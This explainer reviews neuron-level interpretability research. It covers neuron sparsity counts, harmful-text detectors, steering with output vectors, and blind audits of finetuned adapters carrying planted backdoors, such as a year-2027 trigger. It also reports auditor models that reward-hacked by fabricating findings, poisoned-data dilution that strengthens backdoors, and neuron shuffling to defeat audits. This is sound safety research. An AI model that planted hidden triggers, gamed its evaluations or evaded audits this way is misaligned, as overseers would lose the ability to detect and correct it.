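Random text makes this test fairly easy. For example, someone might describe the neuron that fires on "return" in Go code only as "fires on computer code." In a test with 50 passages that activate the neuron and 50 random ones, two of which contain code, this description would be right 98 times out of 100. If the random passages were replaced with Python code, it would be right only half the time. High accuracy against random text therefore shows that a description has the right general subject, but not that it is precise.

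Accuracy in a balanced test is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a rarely active neuron's description would cause. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

Simulation is a harder test, because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The researchers remove the neuron, which increases the loss, and then put the predicted activations in its place. They measure the recovery as

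recovered share = (loss without the neuron − loss with simulated activations) / (largest restorable loss).

Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that increase can be recovered. If the simulation lowers the loss by 0.00584, it recovers 73% of the recoverable part, the share that Tigges and colleagues report. In this example, that is 58% of the total increase. Their result applies to strong activations, where descriptions work best. It is still much better evidence than a plausible description alone, because a vague description would put activations on the wrong tokens and recover little of the increase.

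In a third test, a model used descriptions of neurons to write text that activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This rules out descriptions that merely summarize a few passages. But a description can pass by identifying only one good trigger, so the test can't show that the neuron has no others.

Together, these results suggest that neurons in a larger and quite different model are also readable. None of them tests the second finding, about moving an output vector between layers, or the third, which requires counting the neurons behind a fact. Goodfire also has less evidence for very large models. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but all the sparsity figures in the technical paper come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

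### From 14,000 neurons to 286,000

The post by inneratom-ai, published five days after the Fellows' work, tested whether sparsity holds across model sizes and families. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, 17 of them dense, had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the increase Goodfire had accepted.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million, so the number needed grew by a factor of

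36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20.

That is the rise from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. To get by with 14,000, the largest model would have had to need only about 1% of its neurons. The other dense families showed the same pattern:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
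| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. It also depended on factors other than size, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needed more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

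These counts may be too high because the procedure keeps the neurons with the strongest activations. A neuron's effect also depends on the length of its output vector and on how later layers respond, so a method that ranked neurons by effect might keep the same accuracy with fewer neurons.

The study also shows how much Goodfire's headline figure depends on leaving out the shared expert. All the neurons in that expert stayed active in Goodfire's experiment. Including them, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. The numbers fit a shared expert with 512 neurons in each layer:

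(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%.

When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could be removed too, the model needed 12% of its neurons to stay within the same loss limit. The model is still sparser than the Gemma models, but by a smaller margin than with Goodfire's figure.

This challenges the view that neurons make a large model simple, but it doesn't contradict the Fellows' first two findings. The study counted neurons without reading them, so all 286,000 could still have a clear meaning, and it didn't move any outputs between layers. It bears somewhat on the third finding because it indicates how much activity surrounds a traced fact. If Llama-3.1-8B needed a share of its neurons within Gemma 3's range, it would use 99,000 to 174,000 per token, compared with the 44 to 273 whose removal erased most of the Fellows' test facts. The first range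 includes every neuron that affects the prediction, including through grammar, topic and style, while the second includes only enough of the neurons supporting one answer to remove that answer.

### How experts make neurons look selective

A model's size matters, and so does whether it is dense or a mixture of experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* used probes limited to a few neurons to compare experts with dense MLP layers, and found that the neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic. The gap widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts for each token. The results in Goodfire's technical paper may therefore be more favorable than the same tests would give on a dense model. However, Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both kinds, and his 90% estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, which is dense.

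Some of the difference could come from the text that the router sends to each expert. Suppose a neuron fires on the word "bank" in any sense, but the router sends its expert only text about money. The neuron will look specific to finance, although the router did the sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The check has not yet covered Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not carry over.

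Studies of what activates neurons in dense models continue to find several meanings per neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break a neuron's triggers into simple conditions and then groups similar conditions. One neuron, for example, had separate groups for expressions of cause and for uses of prepositions. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models studied, a simplified version of the method found an average of about five groups per neuron. The Fellows' first finding is about outputs, so this doesn't count against it.

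*Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept also respond to others, but at different strengths. The activations for each concept formed roughly a bell curve, with little overlap between the curves. If a neuron's activation is usually near 2 for one concept and near 6 for another, a reading of 2.3 probably means the first concept is present. A simple threshold would work for the stronger concept but not the weaker one, because activations for the stronger concept would also pass the lower threshold. This result doesn't contradict the Fellows' first finding, but it complicates Goodfire's focus on strong activations, since keeping only those could remove the weaker concept altogether.

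### Unusual text and complex behavior

All these measurements also depend on the text researchers use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked Goodfire which prompts and documents its results came from. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behavior in new situations, so success on familiar text may be weak evidence of its value. The post proposes that, at minimum, an explanation should help people predict what the model will do better than the prompt alone does.

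The post also lists texts that would make a harder test. They include patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, random words, strange tokens that cause models to malfunction, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The list also includes text that developers gave special weight in training, such as a document describing how the model should behave. Neither this post nor inneratom-ai's drew any comments at first.

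The objection is least serious for the Fellows' first finding, because a neuron's output vector is the same for any text. It is more serious for the second, because moving an output to another layer might have a different effect in a jailbreak than in a plain sentence. The 18 test facts are also weak evidence of how a model recalls something it has only just learned from the prompt.

A researcher at Transluce, the lab behind the automated descriptions of Llama's neurons, has raised a different problem, saying that neuron descriptions and circuits were not enough to explain complex behavior. Transluce has little reason to understate what neurons can do, since it has also shown that small circuits of neurons can reproduce a model's behavior. The comment doesn't contradict any of the three findings, which concern what neurons add and which neurons support a simple fact. Explaining why a model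 deceived someone over a long conversation would also require explaining how thousands of such contributions interact.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the connections. Turner and colleagues point out that two components can be strongly connected in the weights even though they are never active together on real text. These connections arise because everything has to pass through the relatively small residual stream. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Neurons write to the same stream, so someone could understand two neurons perfectly and still misjudge whether one influences the other.

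Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain a model completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer safety issues. A monitor that reads neurons to catch these issues doesn't need to account for all 286,000 neurons active on a token, as long as the few it uses respond reliably to the behavior it is meant to detect.

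## Detecting harmful text and steering behavior with neurons

The first half of Part 2 tests whether a few chosen neurons can detect harmful text and steer a model's behavior. Shone and Dunlap used neurons from open-weight models as detectors, each flagging a text if the neuron fires on it, and used the neurons' output vectors as steering vectors. They call the detectors "zero-shot," the usual machine learning term for doing a task without examples of it, because nobody has to label harmful texts or train another network.

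The term describes only the task itself, not the preparation. Before the search can start, someone has to collect the passages that activate each neuron most, have a language model describe the neurons, and calculate the J-lens matrices. This could easily take more work than labeling a few hundred texts, but it has to be done only once for each model. After that, building a new detector takes little more than a search.

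### Choosing the neurons

Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a similarity search to choose neurons based on their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. A similarity search typically turns a query, such as "instructions for making poison," and the information about each neuron into vectors, then ranks the neurons by how close their vectors are to the query's. An agent can also compare different kinds of evidence. It might notice, for example, that the top passages for a neuron described as "fires on toxic substances" all come from paint labels.

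The passages and the description matter most when choosing a neuron for a detector, while the J-lens reading matters more for steering. The John neuron would be a reasonable choice for making a model say "John," but searching only the descriptions would miss it because its description doesn't mention the name.

With a few labeled texts, one could instead test every neuron and keep the one that best separates harmful from harmless, but some neurons would do well by luck. If a neuron's activations have nothing to do with harm, the chance that ten harmful texts all score higher than ten harmless ones is 1 in 184,756. Among all the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, we would expect two or three to separate the texts perfectly even if none of them had anything to do with harm. Choosing neurons by their meaning, before looking at any test results, largely avoids this problem.

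### Setting a threshold

A neuron produces a number for every token, and a detector has to turn these numbers into a decision about the whole text. One way is to take the highest activation in the text and flag the text if it passes a threshold. Here are made-up activations for a neuron that responds to poisoning:

| Text | Harmful? | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a poison | yes | 6.1 |
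| Review of a detective novel | no | 5.2 |
| Plan to poison a neighbor's dog | yes | 4.8 |
| First aid for someone who swallowed bleach | no | 3.0 |
| Request for deadly mushrooms, in slang | yes | 1.9 |
| Soup recipe | no | 0.3 |

A threshold of 5.5 catches one of the three harmful texts and flags no harmless ones. Lowering it to 4 catches two harmful texts but flags one harmless one, and lowering it to 1.5 catches all three but flags two harmless ones. No threshold separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones, because the neuron responds to the subject of poisoning, which the novel is also about.

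Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table has nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, and the harmful text scores higher in six of them, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

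A user of the detector still has to pick a threshold. They can do this without labels, for instance by running the neuron on a large sample of ordinary text and choosing the value that only one text in a thousand exceeds. That roughly fixes how many alarms a reviewer will have to read, but measuring how many harmful texts the detector misses requires labeled examples.

A detector can easily fail if it looks for activations of the wrong sign or combines them poorly across tokens. The John neuron acts through negative activations, so a threshold on large positive values would miss nearly all of its activity. As for combining tokens, if a neuron has an activation of 6 on five tokens of a 200-token text and 0 on the rest, its maximum is 6 but its average is only 0.15. Averaging can therefore miss one harmful sentence in a long document, while taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely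 as documents get longer.

### How well neurons detect harmful text

Shone and Dunlap report that the selected neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Both results are plausible. A keyword list would miss the slang request for mushrooms and would flag a programmer who wants to "kill" a process. A neuron beyond the first layers responds to a token in its context, because attention has brought in information from earlier in the text. A trained classifier has the same information, but it can also combine thousands of activations and learn from its training examples that detective novels don't count as harmful.

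"Generally" and "usually" imply exceptions, and a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are. An older benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how large they might be. It compared 12 detection methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small Google models now well behind the frontier. None of the methods used single neurons. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the test set also included texts meant to fool the detectors. For example, a detector for river banks might face texts about banks that lend money.

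One of the simplest methods was difference-in-means, which averages the residual stream over texts with the concept and over texts without it:

direction = average with the concept − average without the concept.

The dot product of this direction with the residual stream is the detection score. The method did as well as anything else:

| Method | Labeled training texts per concept | Average AUROC |
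|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 144 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 144 | 0.940 |
| A language model asked to rate the text | none | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled texts | 144 | 0.917 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 144 | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | none | 0.695 |

The word-count classifier came within 0.03 of the best method without looking inside the model. Wu and colleagues point out that it relies on statistical biases in text written by a language model, so it might do worse on text from real users. Still, the result shows that beating a keyword method may not be much of an achievement if the keyword method is weak.

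The two rows for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more informative about neurons. Both use a single feature from the same dictionary as the detector and differ only in how the researchers chose it. Choosing the feature with labeled texts rather than by its description closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. Choosing by description should have been helped by the fact that the 500 concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' own features. Wu and colleagues attribute its poor result partly to those descriptions, which tended to focus on individual tokens and miss broader ideas. Picking a neuron by its description carries the same risk, which is a good reason to read its passages and its output as well.

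Asking a language model to rate each text needed no labels, just like using zero-shot neurons. In the table, it scored only slightly below the best trained methods. But it takes an extra model call for every text, while a model that is already reading the text calculates its neurons' activations anyway.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) had already identified "safety neurons" in several language models and used them to detect unsafe outputs before generation. These made up about 5% of all neurons, which would be about 23,000 in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, far too many for a person to read. The neurons that mattered most for safety also overlapped considerably with those that mattered for helpfulness, though the two required different patterns of activation. A single safety neuron may therefore be active when the model is just being helpful. A detector that uses only a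 few neurons is somewhat less accurate, but a person can check its warnings by looking up what those neurons respond to and what they add.

### Adding a neuron's output vector

To steer with a neuron, a researcher adds its output vector whatever the context, with a chosen sign and strength. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a separate project, did this with all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B, one at a time and in both directions. With **h** for the residual stream and **w** for the output vector, each push has the form

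**h** ← **h** + *c***w**, with *c* = ± α × *r* / ‖**w**‖,

where *r* is the typical length of the residual stream after that layer and ‖**w**‖ is the length of **w**. Dividing by ‖**w**‖ gives every neuron in a layer an equally strong push, however long its output vector is. If *r* is 40, ‖**w**‖ is 2 and α is 0.5, then *c* is 10, and the added vector is half as long as the residual stream.

After each push, the project asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Pushing one neuron in layer 7 made the model introduce itself as a smallpox virus. So one neuron's vector can completely change a model's behavior, at least on this question.

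The pushes were very strong and often made the model's replies incoherent. The project started each neuron at α = 1.25 and, if the reply was incoherent, tried again at up to three lower strengths. It generated 1,891,603 replies in all, about a million of them retries. Since no push could have more than three retries, at least 38% of the first attempts must have produced incoherent text. The replies were also somewhat sensitive to how the prompts were grouped for processing, which should make no difference. When the project reran 580 clear personas with a different grouping, 536 reappeared. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels, and no person has checked them.

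### How well neurons steer

Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered about as well as trained methods. This result is more surprising, because a trained steering vector is learned from examples of the desired behavior, while a neuron's output vector is already part of the model. How impressive the result is depends on which trained methods are meant, since they differ greatly.

Wu and colleagues measured this too. They asked the Gemma models to follow ordinary instructions while each method pushed them to bring in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

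score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

A response with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 1.2. One with 2, 2 and 0 points has the same ordinary average but scores 0, because a steered response is useless if nobody can read it. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. These are the averages for some of the methods:

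| Method | What it changes | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the instructions | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | the residual stream, through a trained edit | 0.741 |
| LoRA | the weights, through a small trained addition | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | the residual stream, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | the residual stream, along one direction | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | the residual stream, along one direction | 0.165 |
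| Linear probe | the residual stream, along one direction | 0.098 |

A neuron that steered as well as LoReFT would be remarkable, but one that only matched difference-in-means would still steer far worse than a well-written prompt. Prompting had a much larger lead on the bigger Gemma model than on the smaller one, probably because larger models follow instructions better. Current models follow them better still, so neurons that matched trained steering methods would probably still not be the best way to control a cooperative model.

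The linear probe was one of the best detectors but among the worst at steering. The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that causes the model to express it. A neuron uses its input weights for detecting and a separate output vector for steering, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other, and researchers have to test both.

A newer result suggests that the benchmark's earlier results understated how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can perform. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that SAE features could steer almost as well as LoRA on AxBench if a supervised procedure selected and labeled them. As with detection, choosing the right feature made a large difference. But that supervision requires labels, which zero-shot neurons don't need.

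With every method Wu and colleagues tested, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. In *Ghost Hunt*, published a day after the Fellows' posts, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off, in 16 models. They found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss harm to a model's written answers, because a model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph. Steering with a direction from a probe also worked no better than steering with random directions, even though earlier research had used such probes to catch backdoored models. A fair test of steering with a neuron would therefore compare it with random neurons at the same strength and have someone read the answers.

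### When to use a neuron and when to train a classifier

A trained classifier is usually the better choice for a known problem that comes up often. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The probes are meant to monitor models in real time and at scale. With that much text, even a small improvement in accuracy spares reviewers many false alarms, so it's worth collecting labeled examples and retraining the classifier when the model changes.

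Neurons are more useful at an earlier stage, when someone suspects a problem but has no examples of it. If users invent new slang for buying drugs, a researcher could look for neurons related to drug dealing the same day, search recent conversations for ones that activate them, and read the results. These conversations could then become the first labeled examples for a classifier. Because this sample would include only cases that the neurons caught, the researcher would also need to label some conversations that they did not flag. Both neurons and probes require access to a model's activations, which people don't have if they can use the model only through a chat window.

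Detecting harmful text is also easier than detecting problems that don't appear in the text at all, which many safety researchers want a monitor to do. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When the harm is in the text, keyword search, a second language model and a neuron can all detect it, so they can be compared fairly. When a model conceals what it is doing, only methods that examine its internals can detect this directly, but reliable labels for training a classifier are also much harder to get. Zero-shot neurons could be most useful in that case, if they respond to what the model is doing as well as to the words it reads.

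## Auditing a finetuned model for hidden behavior

Anyone can download an open model, finetune it and upload the result. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than 9,000 models have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Harabor and colleagues note that individuals uploaded most of these models and that users have downloaded some of them millions of times. Someone who also hid a backdoor in one would be hard to catch. Users don't know what to look for, so they have no labeled examples for training a classifier, but they can usually get the original model and compare the two.

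Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of the finetuned model with the same neuron in the base version, the model as it was before finetuning, and read the neurons that changed to work out what the finetuning taught. They applied the method to model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The rest came from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes this as happening between models that started from the same weights.

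### Comparing each neuron before and after finetuning

Finetuning starts from the base model's weights, so neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is the same unit in both models, and we can subtract its old contribution from its new one. Suppose that on some token its activation was *a* before finetuning and is *a*′ now, and that its output vector was **w** and is **w**′ now. The change in what it adds to the residual stream has two parts:

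*a*′**w**′ − *a***w** = (*a*′ − *a*)**w** + *a*′(**w**′ − **w**).

The first part changes how much of the old vector the neuron adds, and the second adds new content. For example, suppose **w** = (2, 0), **w**′ = (2, 0.2), *a* = 1 and *a*′ = 3. The neuron used to add (2, 0) and now adds (6, 0.6). Of this change, (4, 0) comes from firing more strongly and only (0, 0.6) from the new output vector. An auditor can rank the neurons by the size of the change and read the highest-ranked ones.

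Calculating these activations requires running both models on some text. An auditor can instead rank neurons by how much their weights changed, which requires no text. This is useful for finding backdoors, because a neuron that reacts to a trigger may look normal on every text without the trigger, but the change in its weights is still visible. Shone and Dunlap designed their auditing methods to find the trained behavior from the weights.

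A large change in a neuron's weights may have little effect if the neuron seldom fires. A neuron with unchanged weights can also behave differently, because earlier layers have changed the residual stream that it reads. Finetuning that alters only the attention weights leaves every neuron's weights unchanged, so the auditor has to compare activations or look for neurons whose vectors line up with the changes to the attention weights.

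All the models in the Fellows' audit were LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trained correction to some of the matrices. Prasanth K K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, writes the adapter's contribution as

**h**(adapted) − **h**(base) = *BA***x**,

where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices. The down projection of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or about 58.7 million. If the adapter has rank 16, meaning that *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, it needs only 16 × (4,096 + 14,336) weights for this matrix, or about 295,000. That is 0.5% as many. Switching the adapter off restores the base model exactly, which makes before-and-after comparisons easy.

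### Old neurons, new behavior

Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text. In the formula above, reuse means that the first part accounts for most of the change. A neuron that added words about food before finetuning still does so afterward, but more often or in different contexts.

Neuron audits depend heavily on neurons keeping roughly the same meanings after finetuning. Transluce wrote its automated descriptions for an existing Llama model, not for the thousands of finetuned versions people have made from it. If finetuning reuses the existing neurons, the old descriptions remain roughly valid, and the auditor only needs to find out which neurons have become more or less active. Otherwise, someone would have to describe all 459,000 neurons again for every version.

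Reuse would also help explain each of the three kinds of model organism. If the model already had neurons that respond to the trigger and others that produce the response, training would only have to connect them to create a backdoor. Emergent misalignment would spread to unrelated situations because the neurons that training strengthens, such as ones for villains or for bad advice, were already general. Subliminal learning would depend on a shared starting point because a neuron in a given position has the same function in both models, so training on text from one model can shift the matching neurons in the other. A convincing test in each case is to return the reused neurons to their old behavior and check whether the trained behavior disappears.

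*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* gives independent evidence for reuse from a quite different kind of finetuning. It examined a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they notice a mistake and try another approach. The researchers found a direction in the original Llama's residual stream that made the reasoning version backtrack when they steered with it. The finetuning had apparently put an existing direction to a new use, although the paper says this explains backtracking only in part. The direction also need not match any one neuron.

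An auditor who lists everything that finetuning changed may still learn little about the behavior that matters. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained a separate network of sparse features to reproduce what reasoning finetuning had changed in a model. The network typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gain, but only about 8% of its features had examples directly related to reasoning. About 5,600 features, or 2.4%, controlled hesitation words such as "wait." Removing these features made answers shorter, often without reducing accuracy. If neurons change in a similar way, most of the entries in an auditor's ranking could be side effects of the finetuning.

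### A blind audit of 68 adapters

According to Xinzhiyuan (新智元), the Fellows' audit used 68 adapters, 63 from public sources and five trained by Shone and Dunlap. Of the 68, 58 had a hidden behavior and ten had none. Some had learned false facts, some exploited loopholes in how their work was scored, and some made assumptions about the user's gender. Others played a version of the board game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it and denies correct guesses.

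The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as matching or exceeding Claude Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. For each adapter, it received a folder but no information about the training. It audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the audits, comparing each one with notes on what the model had learned.

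| What the auditor could use | Correct | Approximate number of audits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% | 70 of 174 |
| Outputs, and steering along the main change that finetuning made | 61% | 106 of 174 |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% | 130 of 174 |

Steering along the main change means pushing the model further in the direction in which finetuning had moved it most, to make faint habits obvious. Steering accounts for 21 of the 35 percentage points between the first row and the last, and the neuron readings added the other 14. But the order in which the tools were added matters, because steering and neurons may reveal many of the same behaviors. An auditor with neuron readings and no steering might have scored close to 75%, or not much above 61%, but none of the three toolsets had that combination.

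Fourteen points is about 24 more correct audits. How much confidence this deserves depends on how often the three audits of the same model agreed. If they were fully independent, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. If all three always came out the same way, there are really only 58 results per toolset, and the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence. (Both figures treat the toolsets as if they had audited separate samples of models. Comparing them model by model would probably be more precise.)

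Xinzhiyuan also reports that, across all 68 models, the auditor with neuron readings did better on 31 and worse on one. The article doesn't name the toolset it was compared with, but it was almost certainly outputs alone. These counts come right after the rise from 40 to 75%, and that rise is large enough to fit them. Improvement on 31 models means at least 31 more correct audits, and a decline on one model can cancel at most three of them, so the net gain is at least 28. The step from 61 to 75% is too small for that, unless several of the improvements were on clean models, which the percentages don't cover.

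If the two toolsets were equally good, the chance of at least 31 wins in 32 decided comparisons would be about 1 in 130 million. The true odds are less extreme because some tests nearly repeat each other, such as those on Taboo models with different secret words. Still, an auditor with access to a model's internals clearly found more than an auditor that could only chat with it. The evidence that neurons improve on simple steering is weaker.

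### Israeli cuisine in 2027

One of the 58 models had learned to talk about Israeli cuisine only when the year is 2027. None of the prompts in the audit mentioned 2027, so the behavior never appeared in the outputs. With neuron readings, the auditor was right all three times.

Trying more prompts is an inefficient way to find such a behavior. If one in 1,000 of an auditor's prompts mentions 2027, then a set of 200 prompts has only an 18% chance of including the trigger, and even then the auditor could easily overlook a single remark about hummus. A trigger made of random characters would be practically impossible to find this way. Chat software often tells a model the current date, so someone who started using this model in November 2026 might have noticed nothing wrong until January 1, 2027.

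A finetuned model's weights are the same whatever the year, so an auditor can compare them with the base model's at any time. The comparison might show changes in a neuron that promotes "hummus" and "tahini" and in another that responds to dates in the near future. Neither finding proves anything by itself, but together they suggest that the model may bring up these foods when the date is in the near future. The auditor can confirm or refute this guess by asking the model about dinner and adding that it is 2027.

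An audit could also help remove a backdoor by revealing its trigger. When Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors by steering, a direction built from the trigger worked better than their other attempts, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger.

The J-lens suits this behavior well because single words can name foods and years. It also suits the Taboo models, whose secrets are themselves words. False facts should be harder to identify. If a model has learned that bakers should freeze butter before melting it, the changed neurons might promote "butter," "freeze" and "oven," which would reveal the subject but not the false claim. The overall figure of 75% could therefore hide large differences between kinds of behavior.

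### False alarms and a lenient judge

The percentages in the table leave out the ten clean adapters, so they don't measure how often the auditor reported a hidden behavior that didn't exist. The comparison by model does include them. If its baseline is outputs alone, and the judge counted a false alarm on a clean adapter as a wrong audit, then adding steering and neurons worsened the audit of at most one clean adapter. That is reassuring about the tools, but it doesn't give the false alarm rate, since the auditor could have raised false alarms on the same clean adapters with and without them.

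As with descriptions of rarely active neurons, false alarms can far outnumber correct findings outside the experiment, where most models are presumably clean. If one adapter in 100 had a hidden behavior, and an auditor flagged 75% of those and 10% of the clean ones, only about 7% of the adapters it flagged would have a hidden behavior. With the mix in the Fellows' audit, where 58 of 68 had one, the figure would be 98%. Ten clean models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Even no false alarms among the ten would be compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

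AI auditors sometimes invent findings. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, and later for identifying a planted behavior. Both times it learned to cheat, by manufacturing alarming results or stating conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, but the researchers also had to include clean models in the training to keep false alarms low. Their best auditor ran controlled experiments, varying one thing at a time, and seldom pressed the target model to confess. Claude Opus 5.5 also had an incentive to guess if it inferred that most of the models it was given had hidden behaviors.

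Using Claude Opus 5.5 as its own judge is less of a problem than it sounds. The judge had the training notes, so it only had to decide whether an audit matched a known answer. Any general leniency toward its own writing would raise all three scores, not just the third. The scoring could still favor the neuron readings, because they supply many candidate concepts, and a report that mentions five possible behaviors is more likely to include the right one than a report that mentions two. Requiring one final answer per audit, and having people or a different model regrade a sample, would resolve this.

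### Would it work on a model nobody had planted anything in?

The experiment needs a known answer, so someone has to plant the behavior, usually by briefly training the model on one topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves unusually obvious traces. As they explain in their forum post *narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, they ran the original and finetuned models on random web text and subtracted one model's activations from the other's on the first few tokens. The difference revealed the subject of the finetuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent that could see this difference identified the purpose of the finetuning better than agents that could only prompt the model. The models tested included ones with false facts, emergent misalignment,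 subliminal learning and taboo words, much the same range as in the Fellows' work.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the marks come from overfitting, meaning that the model has learned its narrow training set too closely. When they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data, the marks mostly vanished. Changes to single neurons might fade too, so the 75% could be partly due to how crudely people make model organisms. Repeating the audit on adapters trained with mixed data would test this.

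Mixing in other data doesn't necessarily remove the behavior itself. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on examples of cheating that came with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time under that instruction, roughly as often as before training. When the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were clean examples with a normal prompt, the rate rose to 16% under the instruction but stayed the same without it, so the clean data had created a backdoor. Together, the two results raise the possibility that one recipe can both strengthen a backdoor and hide its traces, which an auditor should test. They don't prove it, because Clarke and colleagues mixed in contrasting examples in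 a similar format rather than general web text.

The audit also covered only small adapters. Many developers update all of a model's weights, and Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that this changes the weight matrices in a very different pattern than training an adapter does, even when the resulting models perform similarly. A small adapter is more likely to reuse existing neurons because it has little capacity to build anything new. Longer training of the whole model could change what neurons mean, and descriptions written for the base model would then mislead the auditor.

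Finally, the method needs the base model. This isn't a problem for most adapters, but it means outsiders can't use the method on a company's closed model. The method also can't reveal a flaw that was already in the base model, since the comparison subtracts whatever the two versions share. Someone who wanted to frustrate an audit could shuffle the neurons in each layer. The model would behave the same, because the sum of the neurons' contributions wouldn't change, but neuron 2,760 in the finetuned model would no longer correspond to neuron 2,760 in the base model. An auditor could probably undo the shuffle by matching neurons with similar weights, since finetuning usually changes each neuron only slightly.

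### Watching directions instead of neurons

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, also compare a finetuned model with its base, but they look for the main directions of the change in each matrix and ignore neurons. They subtract the two versions of the matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into separate simple changes, ordered by size:

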